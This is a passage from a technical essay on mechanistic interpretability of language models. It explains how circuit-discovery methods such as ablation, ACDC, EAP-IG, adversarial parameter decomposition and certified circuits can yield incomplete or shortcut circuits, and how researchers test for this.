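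A circuit can use any information that the ablation preserves, so a shortcut can depend on that information even if the circuit includes no node for it. In the DoubleIO experiment, for instance, fixing the activations at most of the token positions gave the circuit a cue that the full model does not have.

Some choices of ablation are still better than others. Miller and colleagues argue that researchers should test a circuit specified as a set of edges by ablating edges, and a circuit specified at certain token positions by ablating at those positions. The circuit's description also implies which replacements should be harmless. If it gives no role to some part of the model, the circuit should still work under more than one way of changing that part.

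### Parts that cancel each other

If *n* parts lie outside a circuit, each can be ablated or left on, which gives 2ⁿ combinations. Ablating everything outside the circuit tests only one of these combinations, and it can miss parts with large effects.

Suppose that a circuit contributes 4 to the logit difference. Outside it, part A adds 3 and part B subtracts 3.

| Part A | Part B | Logit difference |
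|---|---|---|
| On | On | 4 |
| Off | Off | 4 |
| Off | On | 1 |
| On | Off | 7 |

Switching off either A or B alone has a large effect on the score. They seem irrelevant if we compare only the full model and the isolated circuit, which both score 4.

If A and B cancel on every input, omitting both may not harm the circuit's predictions of the model's answers. But if they cancel only on the discovery set, for example because A responds to one name and B to another, the circuit will mispredict the model wherever the two effects differ.

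Cancellation can also let a shortcut circuit pass the usual test. Suppose a model picks a pronoun by the gender of the first name, and the part that does this adds 4 to the logit difference. Another part reads the second name and adds 3 when the names differ in gender, and a third part cancels this by subtracting 3. On those prompts, a circuit containing only the part that reads the second name scores 3 in isolation and gives the right pronoun, much like the shortcut circuits in the weight-sparse replication. If we switch the cancelling part back on but leave the first-name part off, the score falls to 0.

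The circuit now fails on a prompt where the cue and the right answer agree. Unlike tests on changed prompts, this test doesn't require the researcher to think of an input that separates the two. It works only if the model contains something that suppresses the cue. If nothing in the full model opposed the signal from the second name, the model itself would be partly relying on it.

### Parts that back each other up

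Backup parts, by contrast, stay hidden because removing one has no effect while another still works. Chen and colleagues describe circuits using three kinds of gate. In an AND gate, a node works only when all its inputs are present. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes a share. The table compares two-input versions of these gates with a cancelling pair.

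| Arrangement | Remove one input | Remove both inputs |
|---|---|---|
| AND gate | Node stops working | Node stops working |
| OR gate | Little change | Node stops working |
| ADDER gate | Part of the effect is lost | More of the effect is lost |
| Cancelling pair | Large change | Little change |

A search that removes edges one at a time, as ACDC does, keeps only one of the two edges into a two-input OR gate. Removing the first edge changes nothing, so the search leaves it out permanently. Removing the second edge then stops the gate from working, so the search keeps it. The order of the search determines which edge it keeps. Faster methods use gradients to estimate the effect of removing each edge while all the others are still in place. Both edges then seem unnecessary, and the method may keep neither.

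Chen and colleagues therefore also search in the opposite direction. They start from a run on a corrupted prompt and restore the original activations edge by edge. Restoring either input of an OR gate has an effect, so this search finds both. However, it can miss the inputs of an AND gate, because restoring one does nothing while the other is still corrupted. Comparing the two searches shows which type of gate an edge belongs to. An edge found only by removal belongs to an AND gate, one found only by restoration to an OR gate, and one found by both to an ADDER gate. The two searches need to produce circuits with about the same number of edges, or the extra edges in the larger circuit will be mislabeled.

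To check the labels, the researchers removed one or two edges leading into the same node of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, and repeated this 30 times per node. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one edge did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two edges did clearly more damage than removing one. The comparison between removing one edge and removing two is better evidence than the single-edge results alone, which the labelling partly guarantees. An edge that mattered by itself would not usually have been labelled as part of an OR gate.

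A combined search that uses both directions found more complete circuits. Deleting them from the model did more damage than deleting ordinary circuits with the same number of edges. But the two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that the more complete circuits are better.

If the missing edges are backups, we should expect equal faithfulness. Even the most damaging choice of ablations outside the circuit will not reveal a missing backup, so a researcher also has to remove parts of the circuit itself, as Wang and colleagues do in their completeness test.

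### Adversarial parameter decomposition

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), from a project led by the interpretability company Goodfire, presents a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). VPD divides up the model's weights instead of its heads and neurons, and makes resistance to harmful combinations of ablations part of the search.

VPD expresses each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, plus a small remainder. Each subcomponent is a matrix formed by multiplying a column vector by a row vector. It measures how far the incoming activations point in one direction and outputs a proportional amount in another direction. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, and one subcomponent can span several attention heads.

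The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, 205 mattered at each token.

A second network decides which ones matter. For every subcomponent at every token, it predicts a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there. A value of 0 means that removing it, fully or partly, should not change the output. The researchers then multiply each subcomponent by a mask

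*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*) · *r*

where *r* can be any number from 0 to 1. If *g* is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays fully on. If *g* is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. If *g* is 0.3, the mask lies between 0.3 and 1. The remainder always has an importance of 0, so the model's output should not depend on it.

Training adjusts the subcomponents and their importances to minimize both the KL divergence between the masked model's output and the original model's output, and the number of important subcomponents. A further penalty discourages subcomponents that are important very often, since these may combine several unrelated functions.

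Some values of *r* are random, and an adversary chooses the others by gradient ascent, adjusting them step by step to make the KL divergence as large as possible. In the example with parts A and B, random masks would leave the logit difference at 4 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.2, but an adversary would quickly find the combination that reduces it to 1. Bushnaq and colleagues report that when they trained without an adversary, an adversary used afterward could find masks that made the output worse than random guessing.

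The masks scale weights, so researchers don't have to choose a replacement activation. This avoids part of the problem that Miller and colleagues describe. But a mask of 0 sets a subcomponent's contribution to zero, so anything that provides a constant background can count as important, as with zero ablation.

### Why every combination has to work

VPD requires every set of subcomponents that includes the important ones to reproduce the model's output. The usual test checks only the important ones by themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues use a deliberately absurd decomposition to show why this difference matters.

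For each input in the training data, we could invent a separate component, a set of weights that gives the model's exact output on that input. We would give it an importance of 1 on its own input and 0 on all others. We would then add one more component, with an importance of 0 on every input, so that the components sum to the original weights. If we switch off everything unimportant, each input leaves exactly one component on, and the output matches the model's exactly. But the result is a lookup table that we could construct without looking inside the model, and it would give no guidance on new inputs.

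It fails the stricter requirement. Leaving on a component meant for a different input adds its weights to the right component's weights, which usually changes the output. The output shouldn't change, because the extra component is supposedly unimportant on the current input.

The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the model's answer on one prompt and a second set explains its answer on another, the two sets together should still give approximately the right output on both prompts. Without this property, researchers could find a good circuit for every prompt and still be unable to combine them into an account of the model.

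### A graph of 6 parts and a graph of 150

In the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and searched for the smallest set of them that predicts "her" there. They drew the result as a graph showing how strongly the subcomponents influence one another.

They ran the search in two ways. The first switched off everything unimportant, as ordinary pruning does, and found a graph of 6 subcomponents. The second also required the graph to work under random masks and a four-step adversarial attack, and found a graph of 150 subcomponents. The table gives the probability of "her".

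| What happens to the other subcomponents | 6-part graph | 150-part graph |
|---|---|---|
| All off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random masks | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial masks, four steps | Under 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The small graph looks excellent on the usual test. It even does better than the full model, which can happen because the search used task loss. Random masks did not reveal a problem either, but the prediction disappeared under attack. Including random masks in the search did not prevent this. The resulting graph of 14 subcomponents also fell below 0.0005 under attack.

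The six subcomponents form two pathways. One carries the information that "princess" is female from that word to "lost" through attention in the last layer. The other detects that "lost" is a verb and makes a pronoun more likely. Both pathways also appear in the larger graph, and the six subcomponents are almost exactly the ones with the strongest influence there. According to the researchers, the small graph lacks the parts that suppress other pathways leading to different words.

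The results were similar on "The prince lost his crown", with 6 subcomponents in one graph and 160 in the other. The small graph also predicted "his" when the researchers ran it on the princess prompt. They think this supports the idea that the model treats male pronouns as the default. But a search on a single prompt could find a circuit that promotes "his" regardless of the noun even if the full model has no such default, so this is weak evidence about the full model.

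### The bracket case

The second example is the prompt "< u , v >", where the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547 after "v". Ordinary pruning found 14 subcomponents, and adversarial pruning found 158. The 14-subcomponent graph predicted the bracket when everything else was ablated, but failed completely under adversarial ablation.

Another experiment strengthens this case. The researchers removed the subcomponents that write the output of second-layer attention at "v" from the full model, and the probability of the bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.015. They then removed the same subcomponents from the 158-part graph. With everything outside the graph off, the probability stayed at about 1.000, so second-layer attention seemed unnecessary. With adversarial masks, the probability fell to 0.021.

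The adversarial test therefore agreed with the full model, unlike the usual test. This check does not require accepting the adversary as the standard of faithfulness, because it also measures the effect of removing those parts from the original model.

Bushnaq and colleagues believe the same problem affects much of the literature on finding circuits with masks. Their reasoning applies widely, since most of these searches never test other combinations of ablations. But their direct evidence comes from a few prompts in one small model, so it does not show how many published circuits would fail such tests.

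### What an adversarial failure means

The six-part graph is not a shortcut circuit in the sense used here, because it uses the gender of "princess", which the task requires. It also lies on a pathway that the model needs. When the researchers removed that pathway's last subcomponent from the full model, the model's top prediction changed to "his". The graph even predicted "her" on "The lady lost her crown", although the probability fell from 0.895 to 0.275 under random masks. The attack shows that the graph is incomplete, because the graph works only when the competing pathways are inactive. A shortcut circuit could fail the same test, so a researcher still has to find out which parts the adversary left on and what they do.

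The adversary can also exploit noise. Models may store more circuits than they have neurons, in which case the circuits not in use still add small random effects to the output. Suppose that 200 unused parts each shift a logit by 0.3, half of them upwards and half downwards, so that together they cancel. Random masks would typically change the logit by about 1.2. An adversary that removes all the upward shifts and keeps the downward ones would change it by 30.

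Bushnaq and colleagues raise this objection and try to limit the effect. During evaluation, the adversary must use the same values of *r* for all the texts in a batch, so it cannot tune them to the noise in one text. During training, its values carry over from one batch to the next, so they also have to work on many texts. Neither safeguard is available when the researchers prune a graph for a single prompt, so there they let the adversary control only subcomponents that the importance network had already marked as active on that prompt, and set the others at random.

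The larger graphs may overstate how many subcomponents matter. The researchers argue that all 150 subcomponents in the princess graph probably play some role, since the search would otherwise have removed them. But the adversary cannot alter a subcomponent with an importance of 1, so some may be in the graph mainly because leaving them out would let the adversary add more noise. The number that matter for "her" could therefore be well above 6 and well below 150.

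The decomposition itself also fails under a longer attack. Its KL divergence from the original model is 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Even after 20 steps, the two do not agree closely. If the original model were certain of a token, a divergence of 0.83 would mean that the decomposition gave that token a probability of about 44 per cent. After 320 steps, the decomposition's output bears almost no relation to the model's. Noise in a single text cannot fully explain this, because the attack used the same values across 128 texts. The researchers list this as a limitation of the method and expect that better training could reduce it substantially. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes another way to decompose weights, nevertheless describes VPD as the state of the art.

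The princess graph has a similar limitation. The researchers tested it with the same kind of four-step attack they used to build it, and the probability of "her" still dropped from 0.586 in the full model to 0.443. They conclude that the graph does not yet capture all the relevant computation.

### How much robustness is enough

Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer. They suggest asking which ablations someone would realistically perform, and on which inputs. If those ablations are unlikely to make a decomposition fail, its failure under some finely tuned combination of ablations may not matter.

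The researchers give the example of trying to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing the subcomponents that matter only in biological contexts. The edited model should behave as before on other subjects. If the decomposition has a systematic flaw, the edit could change the model's answers on many unrelated texts. If the only weakness is noise, the edit is unlikely to match the harmful combination on more than a few inputs. The researchers accept that the unused circuits are slightly involved in the output, so an explanation that omits them is mostly but not completely faithful. They consider the much shorter description worth this loss.

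This standard is sensible for editing a model, but it is harder to apply to a claim about how the model works, because nobody plans to perform any particular ablation. For such a claim, it is more useful to check whether one set of masks breaks the circuit on many prompts or only on the prompt for which the adversary chose it. If the circuit fails on many prompts, that suggests part of the computation is missing or misidentified, while a failure on one prompt could be noise.

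Researchers also need to report the number and size of the attack's steps and which parts the adversary could change, because these settings affect the score just as the choice between mean and resample ablation does. A circuit that survives four steps has passed a harder test than one that survives only the removal of everything outside it, but it may still fail after forty steps.

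## Repeating the search and comparing with random circuits

Researchers can also repeat the search with a new sample of prompts, a new wording or a new random seed. Often they get a different circuit with about the same score. The search may be choosing arbitrarily between different computations that give the same results on the discovery set, in which case some of the circuits misdescribe the model. For example, pruning runs on the same prompts produced circuits that gave opposite pronouns on new ones. Alternatively, the model may contain interchangeable copies of one mechanism, and each search finds a different copy. Each circuit is then accurate but incomplete.

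### How much circuits change between searches

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied EAP-IG, the gradient-based search method of Hanna and colleagues. They drew new discovery sets at random from the original one, allowing repeats. The resulting circuits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.561. At that value, two circuits of 100 edges would share about 72. These circuits were less faithful on average than those found with the other kinds of resampling the researchers tried.

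Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) distinguish three kinds of variance in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. First, the circuit can change when researchers resample the prompts. Second, it can change when they reword the prompts. Third, a fixed circuit that scores well on average can still score very differently from prompt to prompt.

Part of the variance under resampling comes from how EAP-IG scores edges. EAP-IG moves the input in small steps from a corrupted prompt to the clean one, and at each step computes the gradient of the output score with respect to an edge's activation. It then multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation, as if the activation changed by the same amount at each step. Suppose the activation goes from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 2, and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, where the gradient is 0. EAP-IG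 gives the edge a score of 1. Multiplying each gradient by the change in its own step gives 1.8, which is closer to what the edge contributed.

Wu and colleagues use this second calculation in a method called CEAP. They prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by how much ablating each one changes the output, whereas EAP-IG may not. They tested CEAP on three tasks with two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and comparing the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and were about equally faithful. Some disagreement between searches is therefore measurement noise rather than a property of the model.

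Rewording the prompts had a larger effect. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose a singular or plural verb. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups according to the prompt's template, with substantial overlap within each group and hardly any between them. The weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues also had different circuits for different templates. As weights became sparser, these circuits overlapped more, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, so the models may simply have been reusing the same nodes for more purposes.

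Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because nobody can try every template. The conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls it impossible. Low overlap between circuits doesn't establish this by itself, since two circuits can share few edges and still compute the same thing. The researchers have better evidence from a single case. They patched in a circuit found on one sentence, aiming to make the model favour plural verbs in another, but the model favoured singular verbs.

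### Good averages with bad scores on single prompts

The third kind of variance seems the most alarming for a method that selects circuits by their average score. Wu and colleagues define unfaithfulness, *U*, as the distance of the faithfulness score from 1. On a single prompt, the faithfulness score is the circuit's change between the corrupted and clean versions of the prompt, divided by the model's change. In one experiment on subject-verb agreement, most prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one had a *U* of about 20.

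They argue that these swings are largely benign because *U*, like the per-prompt percentages for the IOI circuit, becomes very large when the model's change is close to zero. If the model's score changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, *U* is 20, although the changes differ by only 0.20. If the model's score changes by 0.90 and the circuit's by 0.45, *U* is only 0.5, although the changes differ by 0.45.

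In line with this pattern, *U* tended to be highest on prompts where the model's score barely changed, while the plain difference between circuit and model tended to be largest where the model's score changed a lot. The swings persisted when the researchers found a separate circuit for each prompt, so averaging over prompts can't be their main cause.

Wu and colleagues also explain why *U* tends to be high when the model's score changes little. When a prompt produces a larger change, the most important edges contribute much more and the others only slightly more. The edges left out of the circuit therefore account for a larger share of the total when the change is small, so omitting them does more relative damage.

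This justifies ignoring a *U* of 20 on a prompt where the model hardly reacts, but it doesn't justify ignoring differences between prompts in general. A shortcut circuit can strongly favor a wrong answer on a prompt where the model strongly favors the right one, which produces a large plain difference. Researchers should look at the plain difference on each prompt as well as the ratio, starting with the prompts where that difference is largest.

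### Two circuits with few edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits that were as different from each other as possible. They looked for "sheaves", their term for circuits that can do the task when everything outside them is set to zero. After finding one sheaf, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced one sheaf of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289. Both gave the right name every time, yet they shared only 96 edges, 4.1 per cent of the edges that appear in at least one of them. That is roughly twice the overlap of about 46 edges expected between two random sets of these sizes, though the researchers describe it as close to chance.

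They interpret the two sheaves as alternative mechanisms that are both active in the normal model, but another of their results suggests that the two are not independent copies. When they removed the first sheaf from the model, accuracy fell to 46.2 per cent, about what guessing between the two names would give, even though 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges were still in place. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both sheaves, or the second one works only when the rest of the model is off.

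The researchers repeated the search 20 times. With the penalty on overlap, the sheaves averaged 99.6 per cent accuracy, and only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one sheaf appeared in all 20. The researchers take this as evidence against a common core, but the sheaves seem to share a small core surrounded by edges that vary from run to run. Random sets of edges the size of these sheaves would almost certainly have no edge common to all 20, and a circuit of just the 11 shared edges was more than 90 per cent accurate.

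Chen, Jin and colleagues extracted a three-edge sheaf from those 11 edges, with 86.7 per cent accuracy. The edges lead from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of one attention head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. The sheaf doesn't include the inputs that determine where the head attends, so the head should spread its attention evenly over the prompt. Wang and colleagues class this head as a negative name mover, a head that lowers the score of the names it attends to. The sheaf therefore probably works by counting. The subject's name occurs twice and the recipient's once, so the head lowers the subject's score more.

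If so, the sheaf gets the right answer from a head that usually works against that answer in the full model. The TripleIO prompts would test this well because the recipient's name appears most often in them. A circuit that counts names should choose the wrong name on these prompts, whereas the full model still favours the right one on average.

When the researchers removed all three edges from the IOI sheaves they had found, average accuracy fell to 52.3 per cent. New searches that excluded these edges found no sheaf with more than 80 per cent accuracy on the mixed IOI task. After splitting the prompts by name order, the researchers did find accurate sheaves without these edges, and concluded that no edge is indispensable. But splitting the prompts makes the task easier. If the recipient always comes first, copying the first name always gives the right answer. A circuit that works only on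 such prompts may use this position shortcut, so it doesn't show that the model can do the full task without the three edges.

The scoring rule also affected how similar the circuits were. Chen, Jin and colleagues used another pruning method and compared the circuits it found from different random seeds. The least similar pair of IOI circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.064 with task loss and 0.340 with KL divergence from the full model. The researchers suspect that KL divergence merely retains extra edges that help to match the model's probabilities for unrelated words. It may also rule out some circuits that reach the right name in a way the model doesn't, and the figures fit both explanations.

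### Different edges with the same function

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* presents the best evidence for interchangeable copies. Makou and colleagues used a copying task that doesn't depend on what the words mean. The model reads five words, then a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. They varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran three searches per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

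Pairs of circuits from the same band had a mean Jaccard index between 0.385 and 0.795, depending on the model. The mean was 0.013 to 0.032 lower for pairs from different bands. These differences were small but statistically reliable, so someone comparing only the edges might conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

To check, the researchers ran every circuit on words from every band. They also started from the edges common to all conditions and added those found in only one. These supposedly specialised edges improved performance on other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The researchers also swapped internal activations between prompts from different bands and found them interchangeable, which supported the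 same conclusion.

A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it could have detected one. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the model. The original tests detected differences in both the edges and the behaviour of these models' circuits.

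The result depends on keeping only the selected edges. When the researchers instead kept every outgoing edge of any node in the circuit, as in many earlier evaluations, apparent accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points.

### What decides between the two readings

The most useful measurement compares each circuit's outputs with the model's on prompts outside the discovery set where the possible rules give different answers. Overlap between circuits cannot establish which rule each one follows.

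| Result on the new prompts | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Both circuits match the model | Interchangeable copies, at least for these rules |
| One matches and the other does not | The second is a shortcut circuit or lacks an important part |
| Neither matches | The discovery set favours circuits that misdescribe the model |

Researchers also have to compare both circuits with the model, since two shortcut circuits can agree with each other. If both circuits match the model, swapping activations, as Makou and colleagues did, helps show whether they represent the same information internally.

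Testing the copying circuits on words from other frequency bands was a good way to check whether the model treats rare words differently, but it would not expose a shortcut that works equally well for common and rare words. Accuracy on ordinary IOI prompts does not show whether the two large IOI sheaves carry out the model's full computation or only suppress the more frequent name, because both give the same answer on those prompts.

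### When every search agrees

If every search returns the same circuit, we can rule out some kinds of noise, but not a shortcut favoured by a gap that all the discovery sets share. For example, resampling a set with no same-gender prompts will never add any. If all 77 pronoun circuits had used the second name, they would have agreed and still been wrong about the model.

Larger samples can make repeated searches more likely to agree on the wrong circuit. In the earlier worked example, a target loss of 0.15 selects the shortcut circuit unless at least 3.4 per cent of the prompts are rare. If the true share is 2 per cent, about one in seven samples of 100 prompts will contain enough rare prompts to reject the shortcut, compared with fewer than one in 300 samples of 1,000. The larger samples estimate the average loss more precisely, and at the true average the rule selects the shortcut.

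Circuits can also agree because the same search method found them. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP), which uses a different signal to estimate importance. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a mean Jaccard index of 0.23 when the nodes were attention heads and MLPs. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected these circuits more than the choice of task.

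### Random circuits as a baseline

A proposed circuit should at least outperform a random circuit of the same size. In 2024, Shi and colleagues proposed statistical tests for sufficiency, necessity and minimality. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, in this case that the circuit is nothing special, and measures how surprising the data would be if that were true. With random circuits as the baseline, the null hypotheses are as follows.

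| Property | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The circuit by itself matches the model no better than a random circuit of the same size |
| Necessity | Removing the circuit does no more damage than removing a random one of the same size |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge of the circuit has no more effect than removing a randomly added edge |

We want to reject the null hypothesis for necessity and sufficiency. For minimality, we want to reject it for every edge, since one useless edge makes the circuit larger than it needs to be.

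*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work by Shi and colleagues, among other evidence, that many published circuits fail strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity. Each of its own 75 circuits did better than all 100 random circuits with the same number of edges. A circuit no different from the random ones would come first among 101 only about 1 per cent of the time.

That is strong evidence against luck, but random circuits are easy to beat. In the largest Pythia model, the circuits kept 2.8 per cent of the edges. A random selection of that size has about a 1 in 45,000 chance of containing any particular path of three edges, so most of its edges don't form useful paths. Any circuit that a search selected for its score, including a shortcut circuit, should do better than a random one.

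Li and Subramani use a somewhat harder baseline. They compare the damage from removing a task's circuit with the damage from removing randomly chosen parts outside it, matched in number and type. They tested five models on six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions. Each circuit consisted of the parts that ranked in the top 10 per cent by importance on at least half of the task's 1,000 prompts. Removing these circuits did clearly more damage than the random baseline on five tasks but not on Boolean logic.

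They next compared removing a task's own circuit with removing the circuits for the other five tasks. With heads and MLPs as nodes and EAP-IG as the method, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did on average. The circuits contain parts that the model needs, but it seems to need them for almost everything. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, all six circuits shared 17 parts, of which 14 were MLPs.

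Using single neurons as nodes reversed the result:

| Nodes (EAP-IG) | Median share of a prompt's circuit found in the task's circuit | Extra damage from removing a task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Li and Subramani call the first property consistency and the second specificity. The larger parts recur from prompt to prompt but aren't specific to a task, whereas the neurons are specific but few of them recur. High agreement between searches may therefore mean only that the researcher chose large parts that every task uses.

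Neither property rules out a shortcut. A circuit that always chooses the gender opposite to the second name's could use the same nodes on every pronoun prompt and play no role when the model adds numbers. Low specificity is still a useful warning, because if any task would produce the same circuit, we can't use it to learn what information the model uses for the task being studied.

### A certificate of stability

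*Certified Circuits* tries to make the search more stable. Anani and colleagues create many smaller discovery sets by deleting each prompt with a fixed probability, then run an ordinary search on each set. The method certifies a node or edge as part of the circuit if the share of searches that include it exceeds a threshold, and as outside the circuit if the share that exclude it exceeds the same threshold. It leaves any other node or edge undecided and omits it from the circuit.

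The certificate covers edits to the discovery set. With 99.9 per cent confidence, the vote on a certified part will not reverse if someone adds, removes or replaces up to *r* prompts. If *d* is the deletion probability and τ the threshold, *r* is the largest whole number for which

*d*ʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

For IOI, the researchers deleted each prompt with 95 per cent probability and required 90 per cent of the votes to certify a part, which gives *r* = 9. Suppose someone adds nine prompts. About 63 per cent (0.95⁹) of the smaller sets will contain none of the nine, and in those the search returns the same result as before. At most 10 per cent of the original votes were against a certified part, so it still gets at least 53 per cent of the votes.

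The paper states that a certified part stays in the circuit after such edits. The proof supports a slightly weaker claim, that the part keeps its majority of the votes. If its share fell to 53 per cent, for example, it would miss the 90 per cent threshold and become undecided.

Certification can also keep a shortcut in the circuit. If the shortcut works on every prompt in the discovery set, the parts it uses may receive nearly every vote. In the IOI example, a researcher could then add nine prompts on which the shortcut fails without reversing the vote on any of those parts. The certificate shows that a few prompts don't determine the result, but not that the result describes the model.

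Anani and colleagues also tested certified circuits on data that differed from the discovery set. They report the best accuracy for each kind of circuit over a range of sizes.

| Shifted data | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Reduction in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (images) | 7% | 60% | 94% | 15% |
| OOD-CV (images) | 20% | 73% | 93% | 33% |
| IOI | 98% | 99% | 100% | 40% |
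| IOI-Hard | 79% | 85% | 91% | 2% |
| Greater-than | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The often-quoted 56 per cent improvement is the relative gain on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because image classifiers get them wrong. The largest gain for GPT-2 is 8 per cent, on longer IOI prompts with distracting clauses.

These gains in accuracy don't show that the circuits became more faithful. On ImageNet-A, the full model is right on 7 per cent of the images, so a circuit that is right on 94 per cent behaves very differently from it. Each image circuit is also scored only on images from its own class, so a crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100 per cent. On IOI-Hard, the certified circuit's accuracy is 12 points above the model's, while the ordinary circuit's is 6 points above. The reductions in size are more convincing, particularly on greater-than, where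 accuracy stayed the same with 80 per cent fewer edges.

### Explaining one prompt at a time

If a model uses different circuits for different templates, researchers can also search for a circuit for each prompt instead of one for the whole task. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) does this by looking for the circuit that produces the model's answer to a single prompt. This avoids combining prompts that the model may handle in different ways, but it makes circuits harder to find and score.

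The usual faithfulness score becomes unstable for the reason that Wu, Tonin and Cevher give. In one multiple-choice question, the model's score was −0.04, the circuit's was 0.10, and the model's score on the corrupted prompt was −0.16. The usual formula gives about 2.15. Wu and Barez instead use

NDF = 1 − min(|*L*(model) − *L*(circuit)| / |*L*(model) − *L*(corrupted)|, 1)

where *L* is the score for the right answer and the two values for the model come from the clean and corrupted prompts. This measure, normalised deviation faithfulness, is 1 for a perfect match and never falls below 0. The circuit in the example gets 0, because it differs from the model by more than the model's own change of 0.12. The limit at 0 prevents one extreme prompt from dominating the average. It also gives the same score to a near miss and a complete failure when the model's own change is small.

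Ordinary search worked poorly on single prompts. For IOI in GPT-2 small, circuits of 1,000 edges, each found from one prompt, recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while a circuit found on the whole task recovered about 65 per cent. On astronomy questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, EAP-IG needed about a quarter of the edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to do better than a random selection of edges.

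Wu and Barez noticed that searching on a paraphrase sometimes found a better circuit for the original prompt than searching on the prompt itself. So they searched on several paraphrases, tested each circuit on the original, and kept the best. With this method, circuits with about 5,000 edges (1.3 per cent of the total) recovered on average roughly 60 per cent of the model's performance on an MMLU question.

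This shows that compact circuits exist for questions much more complicated than IOI. But a single prompt can't distinguish between rules that give the same answer to it, and choosing the best of several candidates gives the search more chances to find a rule the model doesn't use. If the right answer is option A, a circuit that favours the letter A can score well. Reordering the options would expose it, provided the researcher also runs the full model on the new order, since language models can also favour certain positions.

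## Models that use the shortcut themselves

Sometimes the full model relies on the cue too. A circuit that uses a crude rule then describes the model correctly, and a researcher who rejects it for being crude will miss a real weakness in the model. Such a circuit can look identical to a shortcut circuit on the discovery set, so researchers have to test the full model to find out whether it uses the cue.

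### Counting brackets by averaging

In one task, Gao and colleagues have a model close a Python list, with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. The right answer depends on how many brackets are still open, but the circuit uses the share of opening brackets among all the tokens so far.

The circuit works in three steps. First, the embedding of an opening bracket (the vector with which the token enters the model) writes to three channels of the residual stream, which act as bracket detectors. An attention head in layer 2 then combines these signals and averages them over the whole context by attending almost equally to every token. It writes the average to a channel that the team calls list depth. Finally, a head in layer 4 turns the average into a yes-or-no decision. This head has an attention sink, which absorbs its attention when nothing else matches strongly. The head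 promotes the double bracket only when list depth is large enough to overcome the sink.

For a hypothetical example of where this rule fails, suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the head promotes the double bracket when the average exceeds 0.15.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Double | Double |
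| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | Single | Single |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Single | Double |
| Flat list after stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | Double | Single |

Gao and colleagues tested both kinds of error. When they made nested lists very long, the unpruned model wrongly predicted a single bracket, and the effect varied with the strength of the list-depth channel. When they put unmatched opening brackets in a code comment before a flat list, the model wrongly predicted a double bracket.

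The two errors go in opposite directions, which makes them much better evidence that the model uses the shortcut than a general loss of accuracy would be. Long or strange text might confuse a model for many reasons, but few would make it close too few brackets in one case and too many in the other.

Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so weight-sparse training did not cause the weakness. This failure is weaker evidence that dense models average brackets in the same way, because the team traced the steps only in the sparse model and a different mechanism could also fail on long lists.

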